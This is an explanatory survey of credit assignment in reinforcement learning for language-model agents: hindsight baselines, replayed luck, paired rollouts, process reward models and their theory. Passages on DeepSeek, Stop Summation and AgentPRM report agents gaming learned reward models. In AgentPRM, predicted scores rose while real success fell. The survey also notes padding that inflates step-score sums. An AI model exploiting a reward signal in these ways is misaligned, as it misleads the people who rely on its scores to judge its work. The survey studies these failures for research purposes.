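| Only the worse one | 9% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 6% | 0 | 0 |

The average update is still +0.0625, but luck now moves the policy in the wrong direction in only 9% of runs instead of 37.5%, and the learner needs half as many runs as with the ordinary baseline. When both tools worked or neither did, the choice made no difference, so the policy does not change.

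This works only because the agent's choice did not affect which tools were working. Suppose the learner instead uses a log that records which tool it called. The baseline becomes 0.85 for the better tool and 0.60 for the worse one, so each tool's average result equals its baseline, and the learner never learns which is better. If the log also records whether the call succeeded, the baseline equals the result and every update is zero. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent in effect treats every result as due to chance.

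A baseline that uses hindsight information provably leaves the average update unchanged if that information is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted. The gap between the return and the baseline then varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline, and usually less.

Engineers sometimes know which facts meet this condition. One system for the video game StarCraft II gave its baseline the opponent's private view of the game. Trade-R1 also used a hindsight baseline when it subtracted the market index's return from each stock's return, because nobody knows the index's return in advance. The subtraction is sound for a small investor, but a fund large enough to move the index would be subtracting part of its own effect.

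When engineers don't know which facts are safe to use, a network can learn to find them. In the method of Mesnard and colleagues, one network learns to summarise the whole run, including what happened after the action, in a way that predicts the return. A second network predicts the action from the summary, and training penalises the summary if it makes the action easier to predict. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control did the reverse, keeping information about the agent's behaviour and removing information about luck.

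The researchers first tested the hindsight method on a simple task in which the agent had to match a number and the reward included random noise. As the noise grew, ordinary policy-gradient learning got much worse, while the hindsight method was largely unaffected. With almost no noise, however, the hindsight method did worse than the ordinary one. Its summary still contained a little information about the action, so it attributed some of the agent's own results to chance.

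A harder task had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second and open a door in the third, which earned 1 point if it had the key. In one version, each apple was worth either 1 or 10 points, with the value chosen at random for the whole episode. An agent that collected every apple earned either 10 or 100 points from them, and this variation made the single point from the door hard to detect. An ordinary learner with a value model needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned to open it quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

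### Replaying a run with the same luck

In a simulation, an experimenter can change the action and leave the luck alone. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain it for models of epidemics, where researchers compare a simulated population with and without a vaccine. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the results of the two versions, the variance of the estimated difference over M pairs of runs is

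(1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)]

The covariance is zero when the two results depend on separate luck, but when they share luck they tend to rise and fall together, and the covariance term cancels much of the noise.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), gives an extreme example. An agent chooses X, a coin flip sets U, and the return is 100U + X, where X and U are each 0 or 1. Choosing 1 is better by one point, but the coin moves the return by a hundred. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the difference in separate runs would take about 39,000 tries of each action, but a single pair of runs is enough if both actions face the same flip.

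Programmers often try to give two simulations the same luck by starting both from the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. Buffalo and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose one version of the model gives people a vaccine that does nothing. The program still makes one extra draw for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event gets a different draw than in the other version. Infections and recoveries then differ even though the vaccine has no effect. They propose computing each draw from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so that the same event gets the same draw in both versions.

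Li and colleagues use replays to divide the credit for one run among its actions. Let Y be the actual return, and let Y_Z be the return in a replay that replaces the actions in some set Z with fresh choices from the policy. The effect of the original actions in Z is

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

To turn this into a credit for each action, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. An action's credit is the average change in f when it is replaced, taken over every possible order of replacing the actions one by one. An action that makes no difference in any replay gets zero credit. A long run has too many sets of actions to try, so the method estimates the credits from a sample of replays.

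The replay reuses the original luck until it reaches a new combination of situation and action, and then it has to draw new luck. Luck therefore cancels best when the replay changes few actions or when most of the luck does not depend on what the agent does.

In Li and colleagues' main test, a 100-step task, the first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides, and later actions have no effect. Li and colleagues argue that a good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit on a successful skill run than on a luck run. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both. Ordinary advantages met only the first condition.

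The second condition is debatable. The credits were computed for a policy that acts at random, for which both branches are worth about half a point. The first choice therefore did not change the agent's expected score, and an advantage near zero correctly measures the quality of that decision. The Shapley credit instead measures how much the first choice mattered given that the agent later played the skill branch well.

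They then used the credits for training, with 50 training runs per setting. Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new method or better. They also tested the methods with random noise, with a standard deviation of 3, added to the reward at every step. This noise comes to almost 30 points over a whole run, while the best policy is worth only half a point more than the luck branch. With the noise, the new method succeeded more often than any of the ten alternatives, and two standard policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, failed.

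In another task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and each reward had noise of 10 points. The new method succeeded in all 1,000 training runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. The replay doubled the number of simulated steps per episode, but the method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO. All of these tasks were very small, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on standard video games or simulated robots.

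### Giving a whole group the same faults

GRPO training already runs a language-model agent on each task several times, so the simplest approach is to give all the rollouts in a group the same luck. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calls these paired rollouts. Before each group starts, the simulator draws a new schedule that fixes which tool calls will fail and whether the grader will make a mistake. Each rollout in the group then makes its own choices under that schedule.

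The schedule uses the event keys of Buffalo and colleagues. A key consists of the tool, the record the call concerns and the number of times the agent has already made that call. When agents in two rollouts request the same order for the first time, they get the same random outcome, even if one of them made other calls first or worded its request differently. Their results can still differ, because an agent that waits out a rate limit will get through and one that does not will keep failing.

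To measure how much luck there is to remove, Sakib divides the variance of the reward on a task into two parts. The first, σ²_env, is how much the average reward differs between schedules. The second, σ²_pol, is how much rewards differ between rollouts under the same schedule. The luck share is

λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol)

The difference between two rollouts' rewards has a variance of 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) if their schedules are separate. Sharing a schedule reduces this by the fraction λ, to 2σ²_pol. Besides skill, σ²_pol includes the randomness in the policy's own choices and cases where a fault hurts one approach but not another.

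Sakib trained a model with 2 billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. It had 13 tools for jobs such as looking up orders, changing addresses and issuing refunds, and about a quarter of its calls hit a fault. To estimate the luck share, he ran 16 tasks under eight schedules each, with eight rollouts per schedule. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after. At a share of 0.35, measuring the difference between two rollouts equally well would take about 1.5 times as many comparisons under separate schedules as under a shared one.

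These figures do not measure how much luck real tools involve. In the first version of the simulator, the luck share was only 0.03. Sakib then changed the faults and tasks, partly to fix defects, and settled on a mixture of faults that produced an appreciable amount of luck.

### Groups that differ only by grading errors

Mistakes by the grader can create differences where none exist. Suppose that all G rollouts in a group are correct, but the grader marks each correct answer as wrong with probability q. The group shows a spurious difference unless the grader gets every rollout right or every rollout wrong, so the probability of a spurious difference is

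1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

If the grader's errors are independent across eight correct rollouts, the chance that it fails at least one of them is 15% at an error rate of 2%, 34% at 5% and 57% at 10%. When it fails exactly one, GRPO penalizes that correct rollout with an advantage of −2.47 and gives the others +0.35 each. Under a shared schedule, the grader makes the same mistake on the whole group, so all the rewards are equal and the group produces no update. In training with a 10% error rate, 55.8% of the all-correct groups with separate schedules showed a spurious difference in reward, compared with none of the 3,989 all-correct groups with a shared schedule.

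Sakib gives an example in which pairing makes learning noisier. A policy chooses with equal probability between an action that is always right and one that is always wrong, and the grader marks right answers as wrong 10% of the time. In groups of eight, pairing lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the update by a factor of 2.2, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

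When mistakes are separate, a typical group loses at most one correct mark and its update shrinks a little, whereas shared mistakes remove the entire update from one group in ten and leave the other nine with the full update. This all-or-nothing pattern adds more noise than pairing removes, because here all the successful rollouts push the policy in the same direction and the full update is large.

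For grading errors of this kind, Sakib derives the exact condition under which pairing makes the update less noisy:

E‖g‖² < (1/G²) E[Σ r_i ‖S_i − S̄‖²]

On the left, g is the update the group would produce without grading errors. On the right, r_i is 1 for a truly correct rollout and 0 otherwise, S_i is the direction in which rollout i pushes the policy, and S̄ is the group's average direction. Pairing helps when the successful rollouts push in very different directions. A policy with one adjustable number can move only along one line, but a language model has millions, so its rollouts can push in many directions. At all eight stages of training that Sakib checked, the left side was between 19% and 27% of the right.

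### Did pairing improve learning?

Sakib trained three pairs of models with tool faults and three with grading errors. The two models in each pair saw the same tasks in the same order, but one had shared schedules and the other had separate ones. He registered his main criterion after a first pilot run and before the other runs. For each kind of noise, shared schedules had to raise the average success rate over the course of training by at least 0.03, and the model with shared schedules had to do better in all three pairs. The results did not meet this criterion for either kind of noise.

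| Noise and measure | Shared schedule | Separate schedules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average over training | 0.629 | 0.592 | +0.037 |
| Tool faults, final success | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 points |
| Grading errors, average over training | 0.864 | 0.862 | +0.003 |
| Grading errors, final success | 89.4% | 88.0% | +1.4 points |

(Sakib calculated the differences before rounding.)

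Under tool faults, the average difference over training was large enough, but one pair was slightly negative (−0.002), and the 95% interval runs from −0.004 to +0.078. Final success was higher with pairing in all three pairs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. If pairing had no effect, all three differences would still be positive one time in eight, so the average gain of 5.1 points is encouraging but not firm evidence.

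Under grading errors, the interval for the average over training extends from −0.029 to +0.033, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm. There was also little room for improvement, since models trained without any noise reached 89.9%, less than two points above the models with separate grading errors. A false failure punishes a correct rollout, but these mistakes mostly averaged out over thousands of groups.

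Sakib also measured the variance of the updates directly. Pairing lowered it by 21% to 30% under grading errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults, at every stage he checked. Yet most of those measurements came from the run whose pair showed no benefit over the course of training, so lower variance did not reliably bring faster learning.

One possible reason is that pairing has drawbacks. Under tool faults, just over half of the paired groups had eight identical rewards and so provided no training signal, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules. Each training step also included only 24 schedules instead of 192. The smaller number did not visibly hurt the model's performance on two kinds of fault that were absent from its training, where it did 2.3 points better than the models with separate schedules.

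Three pairs are very few for effects of this size. When Sakib repeated one run with the same settings on a different type of processor, its average over training rose from 0.852 to 0.902, more than either of the differences he was trying to measure.

### Why most real events do not allow this

An ordinary baseline needs only a prediction of the result or several attempts at the same task. Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition requires good estimates of every situation's value and probability. A hindsight baseline requires a record of the chance events that the agent's action did not affect. Shapley credits and paired rollouts require a simulator or another system in which engineers can repeat the same chance events.

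A simulator that can copy and resume its state also makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) had a trained agent play a survival game and, at regular intervals, ran seven continuations from the same point. They resumed the game from the end of the best one, which raised the average return by 12.8%. But at 85% of these points, all seven continuations began with the same action. When the researchers gave the seven continuations the same random events, the gap between the best and the average shrank substantially. Most of the gain had come from selecting lucky continuations, so the higher return did not mean that the agent was making better decisions.

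Outside a simulator, nobody can go back and choose again. Buffalo and colleagues cite the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can see what happened under the treatment a person received but not what would have happened under another. A surgeon, for example, cannot operate twice on the same patient with the same luck. A hospital can compare the result with a baseline, the average for similar patients, but the difference still includes all the luck of the particular operation.

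Information learned after a result can sometimes help separate luck from skill. If a post-mortem shows a rare disorder that no test would have revealed, the hospital can take that into account when it judges the surgeon. But if the post-mortem shows internal bleeding, the surgeon may have caused it, and making the same allowance could excuse a mistake. Someone has to judge which findings the surgeon could have influenced.

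Markets and forecasting are partial exceptions because they allow different choices to be compared under the same luck. An investor whose trades are too small to move prices can test different trades against last year's prices, though last year is only one sample of how chance could have moved the market. A forecast does not affect the event, so a single result can be used to score every possible forecast of it. That result can still, by chance, favour an overconfident forecast over one that gave the correct probability.

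## Judging each step instead of the result

Baselines, hindsight and replays all start from a result and try to remove the luck from it. Engineers can instead score the intermediate steps, usually with a model trained to do so, called a process reward model. Its scores can still depend on luck if its training labels come from the results of further runs, as they often do.

### How a process reward model works

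Engineers build and use a process reward model in four stages:

1. A language model writes many solutions to each problem, with one step per line.
2. People or software label the steps, usually as correct or incorrect.
3. Engineers train a second model to read a solution and predict the label after each step.
4. The second model then scores new solutions that nobody has labelled.

A step's score is the probability that the model gives to the label "correct". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution. Three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

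Engineers can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions or to reward the policy during training. Uesato and colleagues also used them to build solutions one step at a time. Their system proposed 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and repeated this until it reached an answer. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions.

### Where the labels come from

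People can label the steps. In Uesato and colleagues' study, annotators used a reference solution to help them mark the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This was difficult even for school mathematics. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because the annotators disagreed too often or had flagged the problem as ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions. These labels don't depend on luck, because a sound step stays sound whatever happens later, but annotators judging a stock pick would have no reference solution to use.

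Software can do some of this work. A proof checker can verify every inference in a proof written in a formal language, but most reasoning is in ordinary prose, which it can't verify. Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler check that compared the numbers in a solution's intermediate calculations with known ones. With a reward model trained on the resulting labels, 15.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for one trained on human labels. Such a check also cannot detect a bad plan if every calculation in it is correct.

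The third source of step labels is rollouts. The policy finishes the task several times from the step in question, and the share of successes becomes the step's label, so nobody has to understand the step. The label estimates the step's expected result, Q(s, a), which reflects decision quality rather than correctness. But the label averages only a few results, so chance still affects it.

Suppose a good step leads to success 60% of the time, and its score is the fraction of successes when the policy continues from it four times. The chance of at most one success, and so a score of 0.25 or less, is 0.4⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or about 18%. A worse step that leads to success 30% of the time, scored the same way, gets a higher score than the good one in about 10% of comparisons and ties with it in another 19%.

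| Success rate after the step | Chance that four continuations give a score of 0.25 or less | Chance that at least one of the four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 18% | 97% |
| 30% | 65% | 76% |
| 10% | 95% | 34% |

With 16 continuations, the 18% falls to about 0.5%, but this takes four times as much compute. Training also removes some of the noise, because a reward model trained on many similar steps learns their average score. Chance errors in the labels therefore matter most for unusual steps.

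The last column of the table matters because many systems label a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that a correct continuation does not make the step itself correct. The rule is even less reliable when results depend on chance. In the two-tool example, the better tool would pass almost every time and the worse tool 97% of the time. More continuations also make a step more likely to pass. A step with a 10% success rate passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 81% with 16.

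Extra continuations help less when the same chance events affect all of them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies the formula for correlated results and finds that, at a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations carry as much information as five independent ones. He attributes the correlation partly to mistakes in the work that all the continuations build on. But such a mistake lowers their common success rate, which is what the score should measure. A tool outage that lasts through all 500 is a better example of a shared chance event, because it would make a sound step look bad.

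Fan and colleagues report scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognise that it has none. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, and a model of the same type trained on rollout labels scored 28.9. The training problems differed too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

### Two experiments in mathematics

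In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and a set of school word problems. For outcome-based feedback, the model wrote solutions and learned to imitate those with the right final answer, which is success conditioning. For process-based feedback, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also trained two reward models, one on whether the final answer was right and one on human labels for each step.

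They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In every row of the table, the system chose its answer from 96 attempts.

| How the policy learned | How the system chose an attempt | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
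| Imitating its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement from the answer-trained model | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
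| Human solutions, then reinforcement from the step-trained model | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome feedback gave nearly the same final-answer error as process feedback and needed only a few words of human input per problem instead of a full solution. But it left far more bad reasoning behind correct answers. The reasoning-error rates are rough estimates, because each model was rated on only 200 problems and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on how disagreements are treated, so the small differences among the lower rows mean little.

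The reward model trained only on final answers reduced reasoning errors surprisingly well. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to subjects in which wrong steps often lead to right answers. In the two-tool example, a reward model trained on results would learn to score the better tool 0.85 and the worse one 0.60, so it would rank them correctly but rate both as more likely right than wrong.

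Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with GPT-4, harder competition problems and far more human labels. Their annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers tested only how well a reward model could pick a correct solution from a large pool, and did not train the model that wrote the solutions any further.

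The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues graded only the final answers of the chosen solutions, so they had no measure comparable to the reasoning errors reported in 2022.

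The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. The researchers therefore used their large step-trained model to label training data for smaller ones, so that only the kind of label differed. Step labels again did best. Labels that marked a whole solution as right only if the large model rated its reasoning as correct came second, and final-answer checks came last. Final-answer checks thus had two weaknesses, since they counted lucky solutions as right and did not show where a failed solution went wrong.

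Final answers still helped decide which solutions people labelled. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model found convincing but that had a wrong final answer, because each must contain a mistake the model had missed. In the smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. The method relies on chance not affecting the result. A trade that looked convincing but lost money may contain no mistake, so annotators could spend their time searching for errors in sound work.

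### The return to results in 2025

Human labels were expensive, so developers turned to rollout labels. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without any step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how fixed rules determined the reward for reasoning tasks. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), software compared the answer with a known one or ran the code, and a second rule rewarded the correct format. The model did about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time.

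DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts its reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step score "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping it accurate means retraining the reward model repeatedly.

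*Stop Summation* (2025), another project that trained models on step scores, also reports reward hacking and analyses why training collapsed. It traces part of the problem to adding the scores up, and proposes valuing a step by the lowest score that follows it. Emadi makes a related point with arithmetic. If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, a solution has 99 correct steps on average, but only 37% of solutions have no mistake. When a policy is trained to maximise the sum, removing the last mistake adds little reward. Padding can also raise the sum, since ten trivially true steps score higher than five useful ones.

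DeepSeek's argument is strongest where a rule can check the answer and a correct answer is good evidence of good work, as in mathematics but not in trading. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that pure reinforcement learning is still difficult for tasks that lack a reliable reward. In the last stage of training, which covered general requests as well as reasoning, DeepSeek also used learned reward models.

### What step rewards add in theory

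Shortly after DeepSeek's release, Jia and colleagues asked whether learning from only the total reward is inherently harder than learning from a reward at every step. They concluded that in one standard setting it is at most slightly harder.

The learner uses a fixed collection of recorded runs, which include every situation and action but only the total reward for each run. It fits a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on those step rewards as if someone had supplied them. Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice of A or B and then of C or D. Runs with A and C total 1.0, runs with A and D total 0.4, and runs with B and C total 0.8. The fitted rewards then give B and D a total of 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.2, although no recorded run combined them. The totals don't determine how much of the 1.0 comes from A and how much from C, but the learner can choose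 the best combination without that split.

For any policy, the error in the estimated expected reward is, up to a constant, at most

√(H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the recorded policy did. The number of runs needed therefore grows with a power of the episode's length, and not exponentially.

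That result is strong because the recordings don't have to cover whole sequences of actions. With two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, a given sequence appears about once in a million runs, while each action at a given step appears in half of them. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded runs cover every action that the new policy might take, in every situation it might reach.
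- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The reward for an action in a given situation is fixed, and the total is exactly the sum of these rewards.

The coverage assumption is doubtful for language models. A language model's situation is usually all the text so far, so two runs that begin differently never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then amounts to coverage of whole runs. In the example, the learner could no longer assume that D is worth the same after B as after A.

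Chance breaks the third assumption if it affects the reward directly. A single run with A and C might then total 1.0 or 0, and the subtraction would work only with averages over many runs. Chen and colleagues allow this randomness in their sequel on learners that collect their own data, requiring only that the observed total be right on average for any given run. Learning from totals then takes at most about H times as many episodes as the best comparable guarantee for step rewards, provided that similar coverage conditions hold.

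Chance can also affect which situation comes next, and Jia and colleagues' theorem already allows for that. One could count a market's move as part of the final situation, which makes the reward a fixed function again. But then the whole reward comes at the last step, and the learner still needs many runs to learn which earlier decisions tend to lead to good final situations.

### Advantages are safe step rewards, but expected results may not be

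Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards that come from rollouts. They prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid step reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest total advantage is also the policy with the highest expected result. This follows from an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π) − J(μ) = E[Σ A^μ(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps that the new policy π takes. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, raising the right side raises J(π).

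The Q-function, which gives the expected result after each action, does not have this property. Suppose an agent can answer at once and succeed 90% of the time, or take a detour through a second step and succeed 60% of the time. Answering at once earns a single Q-value of 0.9. The detour earns 0.6 at each of two steps, for a total of 1.2, so an agent rewarded with Q-values will take the detour. If μ chooses each option half the time, its expected result is 0.75. Answering at once then has an advantage of +0.15, while the detour has −0.15 at the first step and 0 at the second, where the agent has no choice to make. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which a learner rewarded with Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

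The lemma holds whether or not results depend on luck, because advantages are averages over chance. But advantages are hard to estimate. With four continuations at a 60% success rate, the standard deviation of the estimated success rate is 0.24, which is larger than either advantage in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 96 continuations per step.

### When the result comes many steps later

Emadi is more pessimistic about learning from results. He studies how well a final success or failure can be used to judge whether a particular earlier step was sound. Later events can rescue bad work or ruin good work, and the evidence gets weaker with each step in between.

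For example, suppose that work is either sound or flawed, that each later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, and that the task succeeds if the work is sound at the end. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula.

| Later steps | Success after a sound step | Success after a flawed step | Runs needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 28 |
| 20 | 56% | 44% | 260 |
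| 40 | 50.7% | 49.3% | 18,000 |

Emadi proves that this growth is exponential whenever every step blurs the difference by at least a fixed factor. Let Δ² measure how different the situation is immediately after a sound step and after a flawed one, and let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. With n results, a learner can reliably judge only steps within about

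ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end, which he calls the critical horizon. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 but only 32 if η is 0.7. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of results extends it by fewer than seven steps. Emadi suggests that this explains why value models trained on results often give almost the same prediction for every early step of a long solution. On his account, the results contain too little information for them to do better.

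He reconciles this with Jia and colleagues' theorem by noting that coverage worsens exponentially with length in his setting. The two results also concern different learners. Emadi's limit applies to a learner that judges a step from final results alone. A learner that recognises recurring situations can work backwards. It might notice that one kind of situation just before the end usually leads to success, then that another kind usually leads to that one, and so on. Each link is easy to learn, even if the link from the first step to the last is too weak to detect. For a language model, the hard part is recognising that two different texts describe the same situation.

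How much a flawed step matters also depends on why someone is judging it. In the last row of the table, a flawed step lowers the chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points, so overlooking it does little harm if success is the only goal. The flaw is more serious if people will rely on the reasoning itself, as they do with a proof or a medical explanation.

Emadi's analysis suggests that where step labels are needed, a few may be enough. A checkpoint gives the learner a closer signal to learn from than the final result, and if every step weakens the evidence equally, it is best to space checkpoints evenly. In his example, a chip factory has 50 production stages, 10,000 test wafers, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. The critical horizon is about 47 stages, so final tests cannot reveal faults in the earliest stages, but a single inspection halfway through puts every stage close enough to a test for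 its faults to be detected.

### Agents that act in an environment

In a mathematics problem, the next situation is simply the old text plus the new step. An agent that uses tools or explores a website cannot be sure what its action will do. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, adapted step scores to this case with a method called AgentPRM. It repeats three stages:

1. The agent attempts many tasks, and each action's label is the average result of the runs in which the agent took that action in that situation.
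2. A process reward model learns to predict these labels.
3. The agent learns to prefer actions with high predicted scores while staying close to its previous policy.

The scores are therefore Q-values, which Jia and colleagues warn against. Q-values cause problems only when a learner adds them up over an episode. Here they are safe in principle, because each update compares actions only within the same situation. Within a situation, every action's Q-value differs from its advantage by the same constant, V(s), so the two rank the actions identically.

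Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 64.9% of 134 new games before this training, and in 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after one, two and three rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, succeeded in 76.1% with the same instructions. The overall gain is far too large to be luck, but the third round's gain of about three games could be. ALFWorld is also only a mild test of how the method handles chance, since much of the difficulty is in finding objects rather than in actions that fail at random.

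Few situations came up more than once, so the label for an action, meant to be an average, was often the result of a single run. The reward model had to smooth out the luck by generalising across similar situations.

The agent also learned to exploit the reward model. In one experiment with a reward model trained on 10,000 runs, the predicted scores kept rising, but after 400 updates the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree when this happened, but all their scores rose together, so only the actual results revealed the problem. Retraining the reward model on fresh runs helped, but that is the extra work DeepSeek had wanted to avoid.

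Fan and colleagues took a different approach in September 2026. Their model reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step, and predicts whether the final result was right. Training rewards only the prediction about the result. Checking the steps carefully should make that prediction more accurate, so training on results should also improve the model's judgment of steps.

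In mathematics, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong. That was higher than every other trained process reward model in the comparison, including one 18 times its size. The written reasoning was essential. In the first pass through the data, a version that gave only labels gained 0.7 points, while a version of the same model that reasoned first gained 13.9.

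In agent tasks, training on results did much less to improve how well the models judged steps. On a similar test using records of agents searching for information and calling tools, the same model's accuracy at finding the first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points, and one of them got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking a clearly wrong step.

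Their analysis also shows what luck would do. They prove that the information about the steps in the model's written reasoning is at least

H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

where the first term is how uncertain the result D is before the model starts to reason from its initial reading R, the second is the uncertainty left by its rate of wrong predictions, P_e, and the third is how uncertain the result would remain if the correct step labels Y were known. In mathematics the third term is close to zero, because a solution with no wrong steps has the right answer. In the two-tool example, the result has 0.85 bits of uncertainty before anyone knows which tool the agent chose, and 0.79 bits afterwards. The choice accounts for less than a tenth of the uncertainty, so the formula guarantees nothing.

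Showing the model more of the record would not solve this. If the record includes the tool's error message, the model can predict failure from the message without considering whether the agent chose the right tool. Fan and colleagues saw a similar shortcut even in mathematics, where one of their weaker models kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was wrong while getting worse at finding the mistake.

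## How a judge decides whether a decision was good

An error message at the end of a record can mislead a human judge as well as a model. Process feedback excludes the effect of luck only if the judge can ignore the result and has better evidence of whether the decision was good.

### What a judge can score

The easiest thing to score is the amount of work, such as hours spent, searches run or words written. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which part of a forecaster's score depended on four counts: forecasts per question, links per written explanation, clicks on news stories and the number of explanations written. Scores like these encourage padding, because an agent can add links and searches that don't affect its decision. Chang and colleagues made padding harder by not telling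 the forecasters exactly what counted toward the score.

Judges also give credit for work that cannot help. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer. She and her doctor had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect the cancer in 80% of women who had it and give a false alarm in 20% of those who did not. After a positive X-ray, the probability of cancer would be

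(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

Neither X-ray result could reach the threshold, so the X-ray would bring only cost and risk. Yet 41 people gave the doctor an average rating of about 14 for ordering it and −5 for not ordering it, on a scale from −30 to 30.

A judge can also check whether the agent followed prescribed steps. A good checklist contains the lessons of many earlier cases, and doing more than it requires earns nothing extra. The danger is ritual compliance, in which an agent told to consult the log opens it and then ignores it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the worry that employees will follow accepted procedures and excuse poor results by saying they did all they could within best practice. This excuse covers only what the rules required, while Antipater's similar-sounding definition of the goal covers everything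 in a person's power. A checklist also goes out of date. If the better tool breaks permanently, a rule that names it will reward the wrong choice until someone rewrites the rule.

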